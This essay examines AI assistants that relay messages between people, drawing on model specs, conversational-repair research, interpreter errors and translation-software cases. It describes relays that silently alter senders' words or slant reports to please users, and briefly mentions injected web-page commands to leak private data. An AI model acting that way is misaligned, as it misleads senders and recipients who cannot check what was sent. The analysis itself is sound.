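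The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in situations the user didn't foresee. In the same passage, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgement with its own.

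OpenAI's example there is an angry email that the user may regret. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat a guess about what the user will later want as what the user wants now. For an assistant relaying messages, this is close to a rule against softening the tone without telling the sender. If the assistant thinks the manager's message to Priya is too harsh, it can tell the manager, but it shouldn't send a gentler version without asking, because the manager hasn't decided to soften it.

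The new guidance on context in OpenAI's Model Spec is also useful for relays. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. The model shouldn't turn a one-off request into a permanent preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

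In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model that she is pregnant and, in a later conversation, asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This especially restricts gap-filling, because the more an assistant remembers about a sender, the more it could add to her messages, and some of those details will be things she has chosen not to tell the recipient.

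Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. Several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when reasons conflict. The pregnancy example arguably has this problem, because hardly anyone would defend revealing the pregnancy. A harder case would be a user who writes "I can't come on the ski trip, you know why" to a group in which only some people do know. The assistant would have to weigh confusing the others against disclosing something the user may not want them to know.

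He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. He reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Some differences between the two versions may predate October 2026, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another revision that August. The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

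The most relevant rule for editing and translating has been in OpenAI's Model Spec since the first version in 2024 and remained in the October 2025 version. When a user asks the model to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, the model shouldn't change anything the user didn't ask it to change. OpenAI's example is a programmer who asks for type labels on code that also contains a bug. The model should add the labels, leave the bug and mention it separately. An assistant that treated the manager's date the same way would keep "Thursday the 11th" and point out the mismatch. But OpenAI wrote the rule for a user who gets the text back, so it doesn't cover whether the assistant should mention the mismatch to the manager or to Priya.

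### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering just one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantial edits would be too liberal. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider people's deeper goals and the standards they take for granted, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

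The essay example is closer to relaying than the other, because it involves preserving content the user wrote. However, the user will still read the result and can reject it.

Anthropic mentions translation when it explains whom Claude works for. It uses *principals* to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, normally the user, the company that deploys Claude, and Anthropic itself. If Claude translates between two people, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other person isn't. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest with the other side without representing their interests. Anthropic doesn't specify how closely a translation should follow either person's words, or how to handle their slips and hints.

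### An instruction with a message inside it

"Tell Priya I need the report by Thursday the 11th" contains an instruction to the assistant and a message for Priya. The assistant can look for the intent behind either part, and the results can conflict. The intent behind the message may suggest rewording it, while the intent behind the instruction may be to have it passed on word for word. If a teacher asks an assistant to send a class the sentence "Me and him was late" as a grammar exercise, the assistant should leave the mistakes in. Similarly, a tenant who has taken advice on how to word a complaint wants the landlord to receive that wording.

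So a developer can accept intent alignment, and everything OpenAI and Anthropic write about the spirit of instructions, and still build a relay that stays close to the speaker's words. Appealing to intent doesn't settle whether the relay should do this, because people have intentions about their wording as well as their meaning. The tenant, for example, may have meant to hint.

Users can tolerate a tool that sometimes guesses their intent wrong because they can usually inspect the result, as the manager could with the calendar entry. If the sender never sees the message a relay delivers, the relay may get no complaints about its wrong guesses, treat them as successes and make more of them.

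An AI system also has less information to work with. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI notes that its models rarely know a user's full situation, intent or "downstream use" (what the user will do with the output). With a relayed message, much of the missing information concerns the recipient. The manager may have chosen "the 11th" because of a meeting that Priya knows about and the assistant doesn't.

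### Whom the relay serves

Christiano's definition involves one person, H, but a relayed message involves at least two. The AI may work for either of them, for both, or for a company that neither has thought about.

Suppose the landlord replies to the tenant, "I'll see what I can do," and she asks her assistant what he said. She is now both the assistant's user and the recipient of the message. The landlord has never used the assistant and may not know it exists. If the assistant tells her, "He's going to fix the heating," it has turned his vague reply into a promise, and she may hold him to it.

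Rules about following the user's intent give the landlord little direct protection. In the October 2025 Spec, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority over the model. This is mainly a safeguard against hidden commands, such as a line in a web page telling the assistant to forward the user's private data. It prevents the landlord from giving the assistant orders, but doesn't address how faithfully the assistant should report his words. His protection comes mostly from the tenant's own interest in an accurate report, along with general rules about honesty. A default in the 2026 Spec also helps. Newsroom America reports that the model can take a particular perspective if a user asks for it, but shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. The assistant therefore shouldn't slant its report because it thinks the tenant would like to hear that the heating is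 as good as fixed.

A company's instructions can complicate this further. Suppose a letting agency provides the assistant and has told it to keep messages short and positive. The tenant writes, "This is the third time I've told you about the heating," and the landlord receives, "The tenant would appreciate an update on the heating." OpenAI's chain of command ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, and a request for short, positive messages looks legitimate. But the assistant has removed evidence that the tenant had complained before, which the agency may prefer not to have on file.

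Court interpreters face a similar conflict of interest, so their codes require them to be impartial and accurate whoever hired them, which allows the sender and the recipient to trust the same interpreter. An AI assistant that belongs to one side could follow a comparable rule when reporting what someone said, while still helping its user decide how to respond. Without such a rule, when two people each have an assistant, both assistants might alter a message to favour their own user. The tenant's assistant might strengthen her remark into a request in order to get results, and the landlord's might then summarise the request as a complaint.

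### The case for relays that read intent

When an assistant relays a message nearly word for word, the recipient still has to interpret it, and may have less context than the assistant. An assistant that has spent the afternoon helping a tenant search for "radiator cold at the bottom" has a good idea why she mentioned the temperature, while her landlord sees only one sentence on his phone. Models have also become much better at picking up hints, so literal rendering can't be justified by assuming that they will misunderstand the speaker.

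Literal relaying can also be unfair. A poor speller's message is more confusing than a fluent writer's, although both know exactly what they want to say. Many people would welcome an assistant that removed the difference. Secretaries have long corrected their employers' slips without reporting each one, and most employers would find it exhausting to hear about them all. OpenAI also warns in the October 2025 Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. After approving twenty harmless corrections, a manager may approve a wrong date without checking it.

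These arguments are strongest when the sender is the relay's own user and has asked for this kind of help. When a user says "fix my spelling and make it sound friendlier", the changes are part of the instruction, so its literal and intended readings largely agree. The arguments are weaker when the sender never chose the relay. The landlord gave nobody permission to improve his reply, and he hasn't told the tenant's assistant anything about himself that would help it guess what he meant.

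The recipient can also be better placed than the assistant to interpret a message, because people choose their words for a particular person and count on what that person already knows. Priya has worked with her manager for years and may recognise "Thursday the 11th" as the usual mistake, or know at once which date the report is really for. If the assistant resolves the mismatch before the message reaches her, she loses that clue. She can also ring the manager and ask, but only if something in the message shows her that the date is in doubt.

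## Why a wrong reading can escape both sender and recipient

Face to face, Priya and her manager would probably have cleared up "Thursday the 11th" in a few seconds. People correct each other's misunderstandings so often that they hardly notice, but to do so they rely on evidence that a relay can remove.

### How a reply exposes a misunderstanding

Listeners don't always understand what they are told, so speakers look for signs that they have. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding*. It is complete when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. In a recorded conversation they quote, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, he hadn't managed to ask his question until she showed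 that she understood it.

Listeners can show understanding by paying attention, nodding or saying "uh huh". A fitting reply is better evidence, because its content depends on what the listener took the words to mean. A reply that doesn't fit reveals a problem. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him. He answers that he doesn't know because he's very ticklish, so she asks instead where he lives.

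Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes a real case from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open, and he began pointing to shelters on a list or map. She told him she meant the roads, and he started again with those. Noticing and fixing a misunderstanding is called *repair*, and Schegloff calls this case *third-position repair* because the correction comes third, after the original remark and the reply that showed how the listener took it.

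A speaker can also clarify a remark straight away, and a listener can ask about it. In another of Schegloff's recordings, Marcia tells her ex-husband that the top was "ripped off" their son's car, then adds that somebody helped themselves. He checks by saying "Stolen", and she confirms it. Someone who has already answered may also realise, from what the other person says next, that they misunderstood the question. If all of these chances pass, conversation has no regular place left for catching the error. It may come out when the subject next matters, but that may never happen.

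*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) measured how often listeners ask a speaker to repeat, clarify or confirm something. The study found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of filmed informal conversation, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The conversations were between family and friends in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners in every language used the same three basic methods: a general "Huh?", a narrower question such as "Who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" They tended to use the most specific method they could.

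That figure covers only the trouble that listeners noticed and raised, so it leaves out cases like that of the engineer, who thought he had understood the question. In such cases the speaker has to notice the misunderstanding, and Schegloff points out that this takes some understanding of the reply. In a call to a radio show, a man with a suspended driving licence mentioned that he worked in a driving school. The host took him for an instructor and asked, "What do you do at school?" The caller couldn't make sense of the question, so he couldn't correct the assumption behind it. Several turns later, he explained that he only ran errands to the motor vehicle office and wasn't an instructor yet.

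Two people can also misunderstand each other for a long time when they speak directly. During the Vietnam War, another caller to a radio show discussed both Korea and Vietnam with the host, and they lost track of which country "there" referred to. The caller said American troops were there under the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam and told him to check his facts. By the end they were nearly shouting. Both noticed that something was wrong, but each blamed the other's ignorance or bad temper. They discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back that night with a page reference from the 1968 *World Almanac*.

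### How a relay removes the mismatch

Suppose the manager wants Priya's report by Thursday the 10th, to read before a Friday morning meeting, but says "Thursday the 11th" by mistake. The assistant decides that the number is right and the weekday is wrong.

| From | Words given to the assistant | Words the assistant delivers | What the recipient understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | "Tell Priya I need the report by Thursday the 11th." | "Your manager needs the report by Friday the 11th." | The report is due on Friday |
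| Priya | "No problem, I'll send it by five on Friday." | "Priya says no problem, she'll send it by five on the day." | The report will arrive on Thursday at five |
| Manager | "Perfect, I'll read it that evening." | "Perfect, your manager will read it that evening." | The manager will read it on Friday evening |

Every reply fits what the person replying believes, and the manager and Priya both think they have agreed on a day. At five on Thursday the manager will think Priya is late, but she will think she has a day left. Like the radio host and his caller, they may well blame each other first.

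The assistant's second substitution hid the misunderstanding that the first had created. Priya's reply contained the word "Friday", from which the manager would have seen what had gone wrong in time to correct it. The assistant left the word out because it believed the day was already settled, so its two mistakes have the same cause. A relay that has misread a message will tend to interpret the reply to fit its misreading. The assistant changed almost nothing in the third message, but that message does further damage because Priya can take it as confirmation of Friday.

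Passing on Priya's words unchanged would have solved the problem here, but she could easily have written "No problem, will do", which fits either day. The more of the original message a reply repeats, the more useful it is as a check. In Dingemanse and colleagues' recordings, 48% of requests for repair repeated at least part of what the speaker had said. If Priya had asked, "Friday the 11th?", and the manager had seen the question, the manager would have noticed the change. But the assistant might have answered it without passing it on, much as Ilona answered the Swedish police officer's question about what Alisa had meant.

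The assistant can also provide misleading evidence. If it reports "Done, I've told Priya", the manager gets the kind of acknowledgement Clark and Brennan describe, but from the assistant rather than from Priya. When Priya answers "Got it", she is acknowledging the assistant's version. The manager and Priya have each grounded a message with the assistant without grounding the same message with each other.

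A misread hint may never come to light, whereas a wrong date is discovered when someone misses the deadline. Suppose an assistant turns a tenant's "It's getting cold in the flat" into a demand for repairs. The landlord replies, "I'm not at her beck and call, I'll look at it when I'm next round," and the assistant tells her only that he'll have a look on his next visit. He fixes the heating. She thinks he was helpful, he thinks she was rude, and neither is likely to see anything that contradicts that.

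Even when people notice a misunderstanding, they don't always clear it up. In one of Schegloff's phone calls, Betty asked her sister Ann whether Ann's husband had gone golfing, and Ann answered as if the question were about her own health. Betty sympathised, then asked about the husband again as though for the first time. Schegloff notes that a speaker who lets a misunderstanding pass can seem to have accepted it. Misunderstandings may be left unresolved more often in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a January 2025 study, found that users often started repairs but didn't complete them.

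### Why neither side suspects anything

People could protect themselves by checking important messages even when nothing looks wrong, but experiments suggest that they rarely feel the need because they overestimate how well they communicate.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. The experiment had 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, according to *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a report by Schonwlad from the University of Chicago's news office. Twelve of the sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous.

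Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39% of the time. Speakers thought they had succeeded in 46% of those cases, and thought they had failed in only 12% of the cases where listeners chose correctly. So overall, speakers expected to succeed about 72% of the time but did so only 61% of the time. The news report describes the 46% as a share of the sentences that speakers thought had succeeded, but that isn't compatible with an overall error rate of 39%. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

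An eleven-point gap is modest, but Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) report in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* that 80% of the speakers in the 2002 experiment overestimated their success. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to overhearers, who were told what the speaker meant but took no part in the conversation. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers did. A relay is also an outsider, but it has to guess what the speaker meant. If it guesses wrong, it will be judging whether the recipient understood a meaning the speaker didn't intend.

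A later experiment, reported in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022), found a much larger gap. The researchers sat 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers back to back, so that the only cues came from the voice. The speaker read out 12 ambiguous phrases, each with one of four meanings assigned at random, and the listener had to pick that meaning from a list. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question, an accusation of infidelity, anger at someone for being late, or suspicion that someone was planning a surprise. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 native English speakers in the United States who knew no Chinese, giving them the phrases and meanings in English.

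| | Listeners who spoke Mandarin | Listeners who knew no Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Correct meaning chosen (chance is 25%) | 44% | 35% |
| Listeners' own estimate | 85% | 65% |
| Speakers' estimate | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong when both thought they had succeeded | 48% | 58% |

The last row matters most for a relay, because neither person has a reason to start a repair when both think the message got through. Among the Mandarin pairs, both people believed this 61% of the time and were wrong in nearly half of those cases, or about 29% of all attempts. Confidence was also a poor guide to which phrases had been misunderstood. Its correlation with accuracy averaged only 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

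People should understand everyday messages more often than they understood the phrases in this experiment. Lau and colleagues chose phrases with several plausible meanings, assigned the meanings at random and removed the context that would normally help. They also didn't let people reply. They say the results apply directly to one-way communication such as emails, voicemails and text messages, and only tentatively to conversation. On the other hand, they told participants that every phrase was ambiguous, a warning people don't get in ordinary life.

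There is some evidence from live conversation too. In a 2010 study of hospital shift changes, which Lau and colleagues describe, doctors finishing a shift named the most important thing they had told the incoming doctor about each patient. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor didn't realize it was the most important. Both groups thought the handovers had gone well. Correcting one misunderstanding can also introduce another. When a travel agent asked a man named Y. Bassok for his first initial and surname, he said "Y". She apparently heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He corrected her and spelled out his surname, but she apparently heard the final "O-K" as "OK", because she said OK and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

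Ren and colleagues tested whether partial knowledge of a language helps. They had 116 Italian speakers listen to recordings in either Spanish or a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu, again with four possible meanings for each sentence. The Italians who heard Spanish chose correctly 40% of the time but thought they had done so 80% of the time. Those who heard the Chinese dialect were right 26% of the time, about chance, and thought they were right 54% of the time. In a second study, 296 Mandarin speakers were no more accurate with the Chinese dialect than with Spanish, but they overestimated themselves more with the dialect. So a recipient who half understands the sender's language may be too confident that they have caught any errors in a translation.

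This experiment also counts against relying on a close rendering alone. Before hearing each recording, listeners saw an accurate translation of the sentence in their own language. The Italians had the right words and the speaker's tone of voice, and they did about as well as native Spanish speakers, who scored 42% and thought they had scored 89%. Even when a relay passes on a sender's exact words, the recipient can misread them with great confidence. But the recipient still has a chance to discover the mistake later, because both people can refer back to the same words.

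People check a message when it surprises them enough. The University of Chicago's communications office once heard from the university hospital that there was "a shooting on campus". The staff anxiously called back and learned that doctors were running late because of a film shoot. Because a relay picks the reading that makes most sense, a substitution usually makes a message more ordinary, so the recipient is less likely to check it.

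### What interpreters get wrong

Counting an interpreter's errors takes someone who knows both languages and can compare what each person said with what the other heard. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* describes a study that did this for 57 visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts by Spanish-speaking families with limited English. The researchers used audio recordings to count omitted, added and replaced words, as well as personal comments and "false fluency", meaning made-up terms such as "ear-o" for *oreja* (ear).

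They found 1,884 errors, an average of 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the patient's care. That share was 12% with professional interpreters and 22% with untrained stand-ins, which was no better than the 20% in visits with no interpreter. Training mattered more than experience. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, of which 2% could have affected care, compared with 33 errors and 12% for those with less training.

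The count doesn't show how many of these errors anyone in the room noticed, and it combines errors with different causes. An interpreter who says "ear-o" doesn't know the word, while one who replaces a mother's description with a tidier one may know both languages well and have decided what she meant. The study does show that a conversation can contain dozens of errors and still end with a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A doctor who speaks no Spanish hears a sensible answer in English and moves on to the next question.

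### Helpers who wrote the messages themselves

The clearest evidence that someone can sincerely relay a message and still get it completely wrong comes from *facilitated communication*. In this method, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person types. By the early 1990s, some autistic people who had never shown that they could read were apparently typing full sentences this way. Their families and carers believed the words were the autistic person's own.

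Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested the method in 1993 at an institution in New York State. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, a page of research summaries, describes the design. The researchers chose 12 autistic residents who were the most competent users of the method there, along with nine of their helpers, and asked the residents to type the names of familiar objects in pictures. In one condition, the helper supported the typing but couldn't see the picture. In another, the resident typed without support. In a third, the helper and resident each saw a picture, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and neither knew what the other had seen.

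In 180 trials, there was no clearly correct response to a picture that only the resident had seen, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a detailed account on a website critical of the method. The typing was unintelligible, named the picture the helper had seen, or was a correctly spelled word unrelated to the resident's picture. Residents couldn't name the objects without a helper. The helpers had been composing the messages without knowing it.

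The researchers expected the test to produce at least some evidence that the messages were genuine, and they chose helpers who believed in the method and cared about the residents. The results devastated the helpers. A study by Eberlin and others, which SUNY Cortland also summarises, found much the same. In it, 21 people took a test with helpers who could neither see nor hear the questions, and none showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate, even after 20 hours of training. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi write that researchers had generally discredited the method by the mid-1990s, and that successive reviews found no evidence that the typed words came from the disabled person.

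The test shows that the typed words weren't the residents' own, though the residents may still have had something to say. The case isn't typical of relaying, because an interpreter starts with a message and these helpers may have had none. But it shows how a relay can block all the ordinary ways of correcting a mistake at once. The recipients got fluent, sensible messages. A resident who disagreed with a message had no effective way to object except by typing with the same helper. The helpers felt they were only steadying a hand, so they saw nothing to correct.

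Even the consent process had this flaw. The helpers explained the study's purpose to the residents and asked them to take part, and all 12 agreed by typing with a helper's support. The researchers recognised that such answers weren't reliable and also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee. An AI assistant would have the same problem if it checked its reading by asking the sender a question, then interpreted the reply in light of that reading. The pictures worked as a test because the researchers knew what each person had seen without relying on the helper.

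### When software is the relay

Several errors by translation software became public because they led to an arrest or a court case. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a blog for professional interpreters, describes three, two of which led to court decisions. The blog has an obvious interest in showing that software is worse than interpreters.

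| Case | What the software changed | Who could have seen it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Palestinian builder's Facebook post, October 2017 | An Arabic "good morning" became "attack them" in Hebrew | Anyone who compared the Hebrew with the Arabic | Police arrested him and questioned him for several hours before the mistake emerged |
| A traffic stop in Kansas, September 2017 | "Can I search the car?" became roughly "Can I look for the car?" in Spanish | Someone who knew both languages | Interpreters examined the exchange for a court |
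| A traffic stop in Pennsylvania, December 2018 | Some long Spanish answers disappeared, and another came out as nonsense | The police officer could see the nonsense but not what was missing | Courts reviewed whether the driver had agreed to a search |

The builder had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, and attackers had previously used bulldozers as weapons, so the wrong translation fitted what the police were already looking for. According to reports at the time, no officer who could read Arabic checked the original before the arrest, although it was available.

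The Kansas case, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, closely resembles the exchange between Priya and her manager. State trooper Ryan Wolting used Google Translate on his laptop to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, for permission to search his car. The software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means "Can I look for the car?", and Cruz-Zamora said yes. His answer fitted both that question and the one Wolting meant to ask, so Wolting saw no sign of a misunderstanding. He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018 a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora hadn't clearly and voluntarily agreed to the search, and excluded the drugs as evidence.

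Even an obvious error may go uncorrected, especially when the person who notices it wants a particular answer. In Pennsylvania, Google Translate rendered one of Vismani Canales Carmenates's answers to state trooper Jeremy Hoy as a sentence that included "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". Hoy kept using Google Translate even though he had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle. An appeals court agreed in December 2021 that Carmenates hadn't knowingly and voluntarily consented.

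None of these errors came from software inferring too much about what someone meant. "Buscar" is a common translation of "search", but in a request to search a car it suggests looking for the car itself. A relay that took more account of the situation, in which a police officer was standing beside the car, would have been more likely to use *registrar*, the usual verb for searching a vehicle. All three cases involve translation software from 2017 and 2018, which was far weaker than today's systems, so they are better evidence of how errors go unnoticed than of how often current systems make them.

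A bilingual reader can catch a mistranslation but can't tell whether an assistant has inferred the speaker's intent correctly. Anyone who knows Arabic and Hebrew can see that "good morning" doesn't mean "attack them". If an assistant tells the landlord that the tenant wants the heating fixed, someone who compares the two messages can see that the assistant added a request, but not whether the tenant meant to make one. Only she can settle that, and she may never see the assistant's version. As translation improves, wrong inferences could make up more of the remaining errors.

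A subtitle can refer to the right thing and still imply a position the speaker didn't express. In February 2025, an AI subtitling service used by the Japanese broadcaster NHK gave the Senkaku Islands their Chinese name, Diaoyu, and NHK then stopped using the service. China disputes Japan's control of the islands, so the subtitle attributed to a Japanese broadcaster a name that favours China's side.

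*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical example of an error that would be much harder to detect. The article argues a position rather than reporting data. A patient describes tightness in the chest with an idiom, and the software translates it word for word as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The doctor assumes the symptom is harmless and puts off further tests. "Discomfort" is an ordinary complaint, so the doctor doesn't ask about it, and the patient hears only a calm reply. Lopez Vera expects that a trained interpreter would have asked the patient what the idiom meant.

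Like Fantinuoli, she warns that software gives listeners no sign of doubt, and she adds that translation systems aren't designed to detect when they are likely to fail. Garg and Beck's results suggest that such detection is possible, but a doctor can't see the signs of likely failure inside a model unless the system presents them as a question or a warning.

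## Deciding whether to substitute, ask or pass the words on

When a sender's words and likely meaning differ, a relay can send its own reading with or without marking the change, ask the sender, or pass the words on unchanged. The best choice depends on how likely the reading is to be right and how much trouble a wrong one would cause. A block-building game from March 2026 quantifies both.

### A game with a price on questions

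*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Build What I Mean, in which a language model follows written instructions for stacking coloured blocks on a grid. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them. Most builders assume those two are blue as well.

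Two speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave something out. The natural assumption about what is missing is always right for Pragmatic Pia but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for Literal Lisa. The model earns 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can ask one question per instruction, which loses it 5 points and always gets a correct answer.

If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns an average of

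10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, so it is the better choice when 20p − 10 is less than 5, or when p is below 0.75. This assumes that the model always builds correctly once it has the answer. If it does so only 95% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.70. At either threshold, a builder who had worked out what the speakers were like would never question Pia and would ask about every gap Lisa left.

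None of the three models did this. The scores in the last column follow from the other figures, assuming the accuracy covers all 40 instructions. A perfect builder who knew the speakers from the start would score 340.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
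| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked, while Gemini asked about almost every gap, no matter who had left it. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but ended with fewer points, because it lost about 59 points by asking Pia questions whose answers it could have assumed.

In a separate version of the game, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, the largest difference among the three models. Yet it made no use of this difference when it could ask questions.

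People who followed the same instructions in an earlier study asked about 37.1% of Lisa's and 27.5% of Pia's. These figures cover only the 40 participants, half the sample, who asked any questions. They lost no points for asking and got no answers, so the comparison shows that they treated the speakers differently but not that they would have scored higher. In a pilot with no penalty for asking, the models also asked about almost every gap.

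### Adding the chance that someone catches the mistake

Players of Build What I Mean see the correct structure after every round. Someone relaying a speaker's words seldom gets such feedback, because the replies tend to seem to fit even when the relay has made an error they haven't noticed. The harm from a wrong reading therefore depends on whether anyone catches it in time.

Suppose the assistant thinks "Thursday the 11th" means Thursday the 10th. The following costs and probabilities are invented:

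- An error that nobody catches costs 100, because the manager goes into a meeting without the report.
- An error that someone catches costs 5, and so does a query from Priya.
- Asking the manager before sending costs 6, and marking a change costs 1.
- Someone catches a wrong silent substitution 10% of the time and a wrong marked one 80% of the time.
- Given the original words, Priya notices the mismatch 80% of the time. Otherwise she picks a date without realising there is any doubt, and is right 60% of the time.

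The average loss is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5 for a wrong silent substitution and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 for a wrong marked one. Passing on the original words has an average loss of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 12, however confident the assistant is, because Priya does the interpreting. In the table, p is the probability that the assistant's reading is right. The 0.82 comes from the earlier calculation with the manager's slip rates.

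| What the assistant does | Expected cost | At p = 0.82 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes silently | (1 − p) × 90.5 | 16.3 | 0.9 |
| Passes on the original words | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Asks the manager | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Substitutes and marks the change | 1 + (1 − p) × 24 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

At 0.82, silent substitution is the worst of the four, even though the assistant is probably right. Marking narrowly beats asking, but the gap is too small to mean much with invented figures. Below about 0.79, asking becomes cheaper than marking. Silent substitution becomes the cheapest option only when the assistant is almost certain, at the point where it costs the same as marking:

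(1 − p) × 90.5 = 1 + (1 − p) × 24

(1 − p) × 66.5 = 1

p = 1 − 1/66.5 ≈ 0.985

The 66.5 is the 70 percentage points that marking adds to the chance of a catch, multiplied by the 95 that each catch saves. The general form is

1 − p = cost of marking ÷ (added chance of a catch × saving per catch)

Changing one figure at a time shows what moves the break-even.

| Change | Silent substitution beats marking above |
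|---|---|
| None | 0.985 |
| An uncaught error costs 1,000 | 0.999 |
| An uncaught error costs 10 | 0.71 |
| Marking costs 5 | 0.925 |
| Someone catches 60% of silent errors | 0.947 |
| Priya skims, so someone catches only 20% of marked errors | 0.895 |

The result for an uncaught error with a penalty of 10 suggests that an assistant can tidy up a lunch order without comment. The last row needs more care because the marks lose most of their value if Priya ignores them, while silent errors remain just as harmful. In that case, asking the manager would be better than either kind of substitution until the assistant's confidence reached about 0.93.

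The 10% chance of catching a silent error is a guess, but some evidence suggests it isn't too pessimistic. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested chains of language models that passed a message along, and planted a wrong name partway. With a weak model as the relay, the error was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. But those models were only supposed to re-encode the message faithfully, and Priya has her own reasons to question a deadline.

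Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a general form of this reasoning in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how good its decision would be if it acted now, and how good it would be after each possible answer to a question. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In Build What I Mean, the improvement is 10 − (20p − 10) = 20(1 − p), which exceeds the penalty of 5 for asking when p is below 0.75, as before.

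The more common approach is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but the right threshold changes with the stakes. Dong and colleagues mixed an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point, with diagnosing illnesses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across four kinds of task, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and the models supplied their own probabilities.

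### Overconfidence, unequal harm and absent senders

Those probabilities are the weakest part of the rule. Suppose an assistant puts its confidence at 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time in such cases. Under the rule, it substitutes silently because it expects a loss 0.3 lower than if it marked the change. But the average loss is actually 9.1 for silent substitution and 3.4 for marking, so its choice is worse by nearly 6. Because needless marking does so little harm, a relay that doesn't know how well its confidence matches its accuracy should mark the change.

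Many models misjudge their own accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. A relay with the same pattern would ask people needless questions about obvious messages and sound sure about obscure ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two gave better-calibrated answers than the human tester, but several did worse than a random baseline, and newer models weren't always better.

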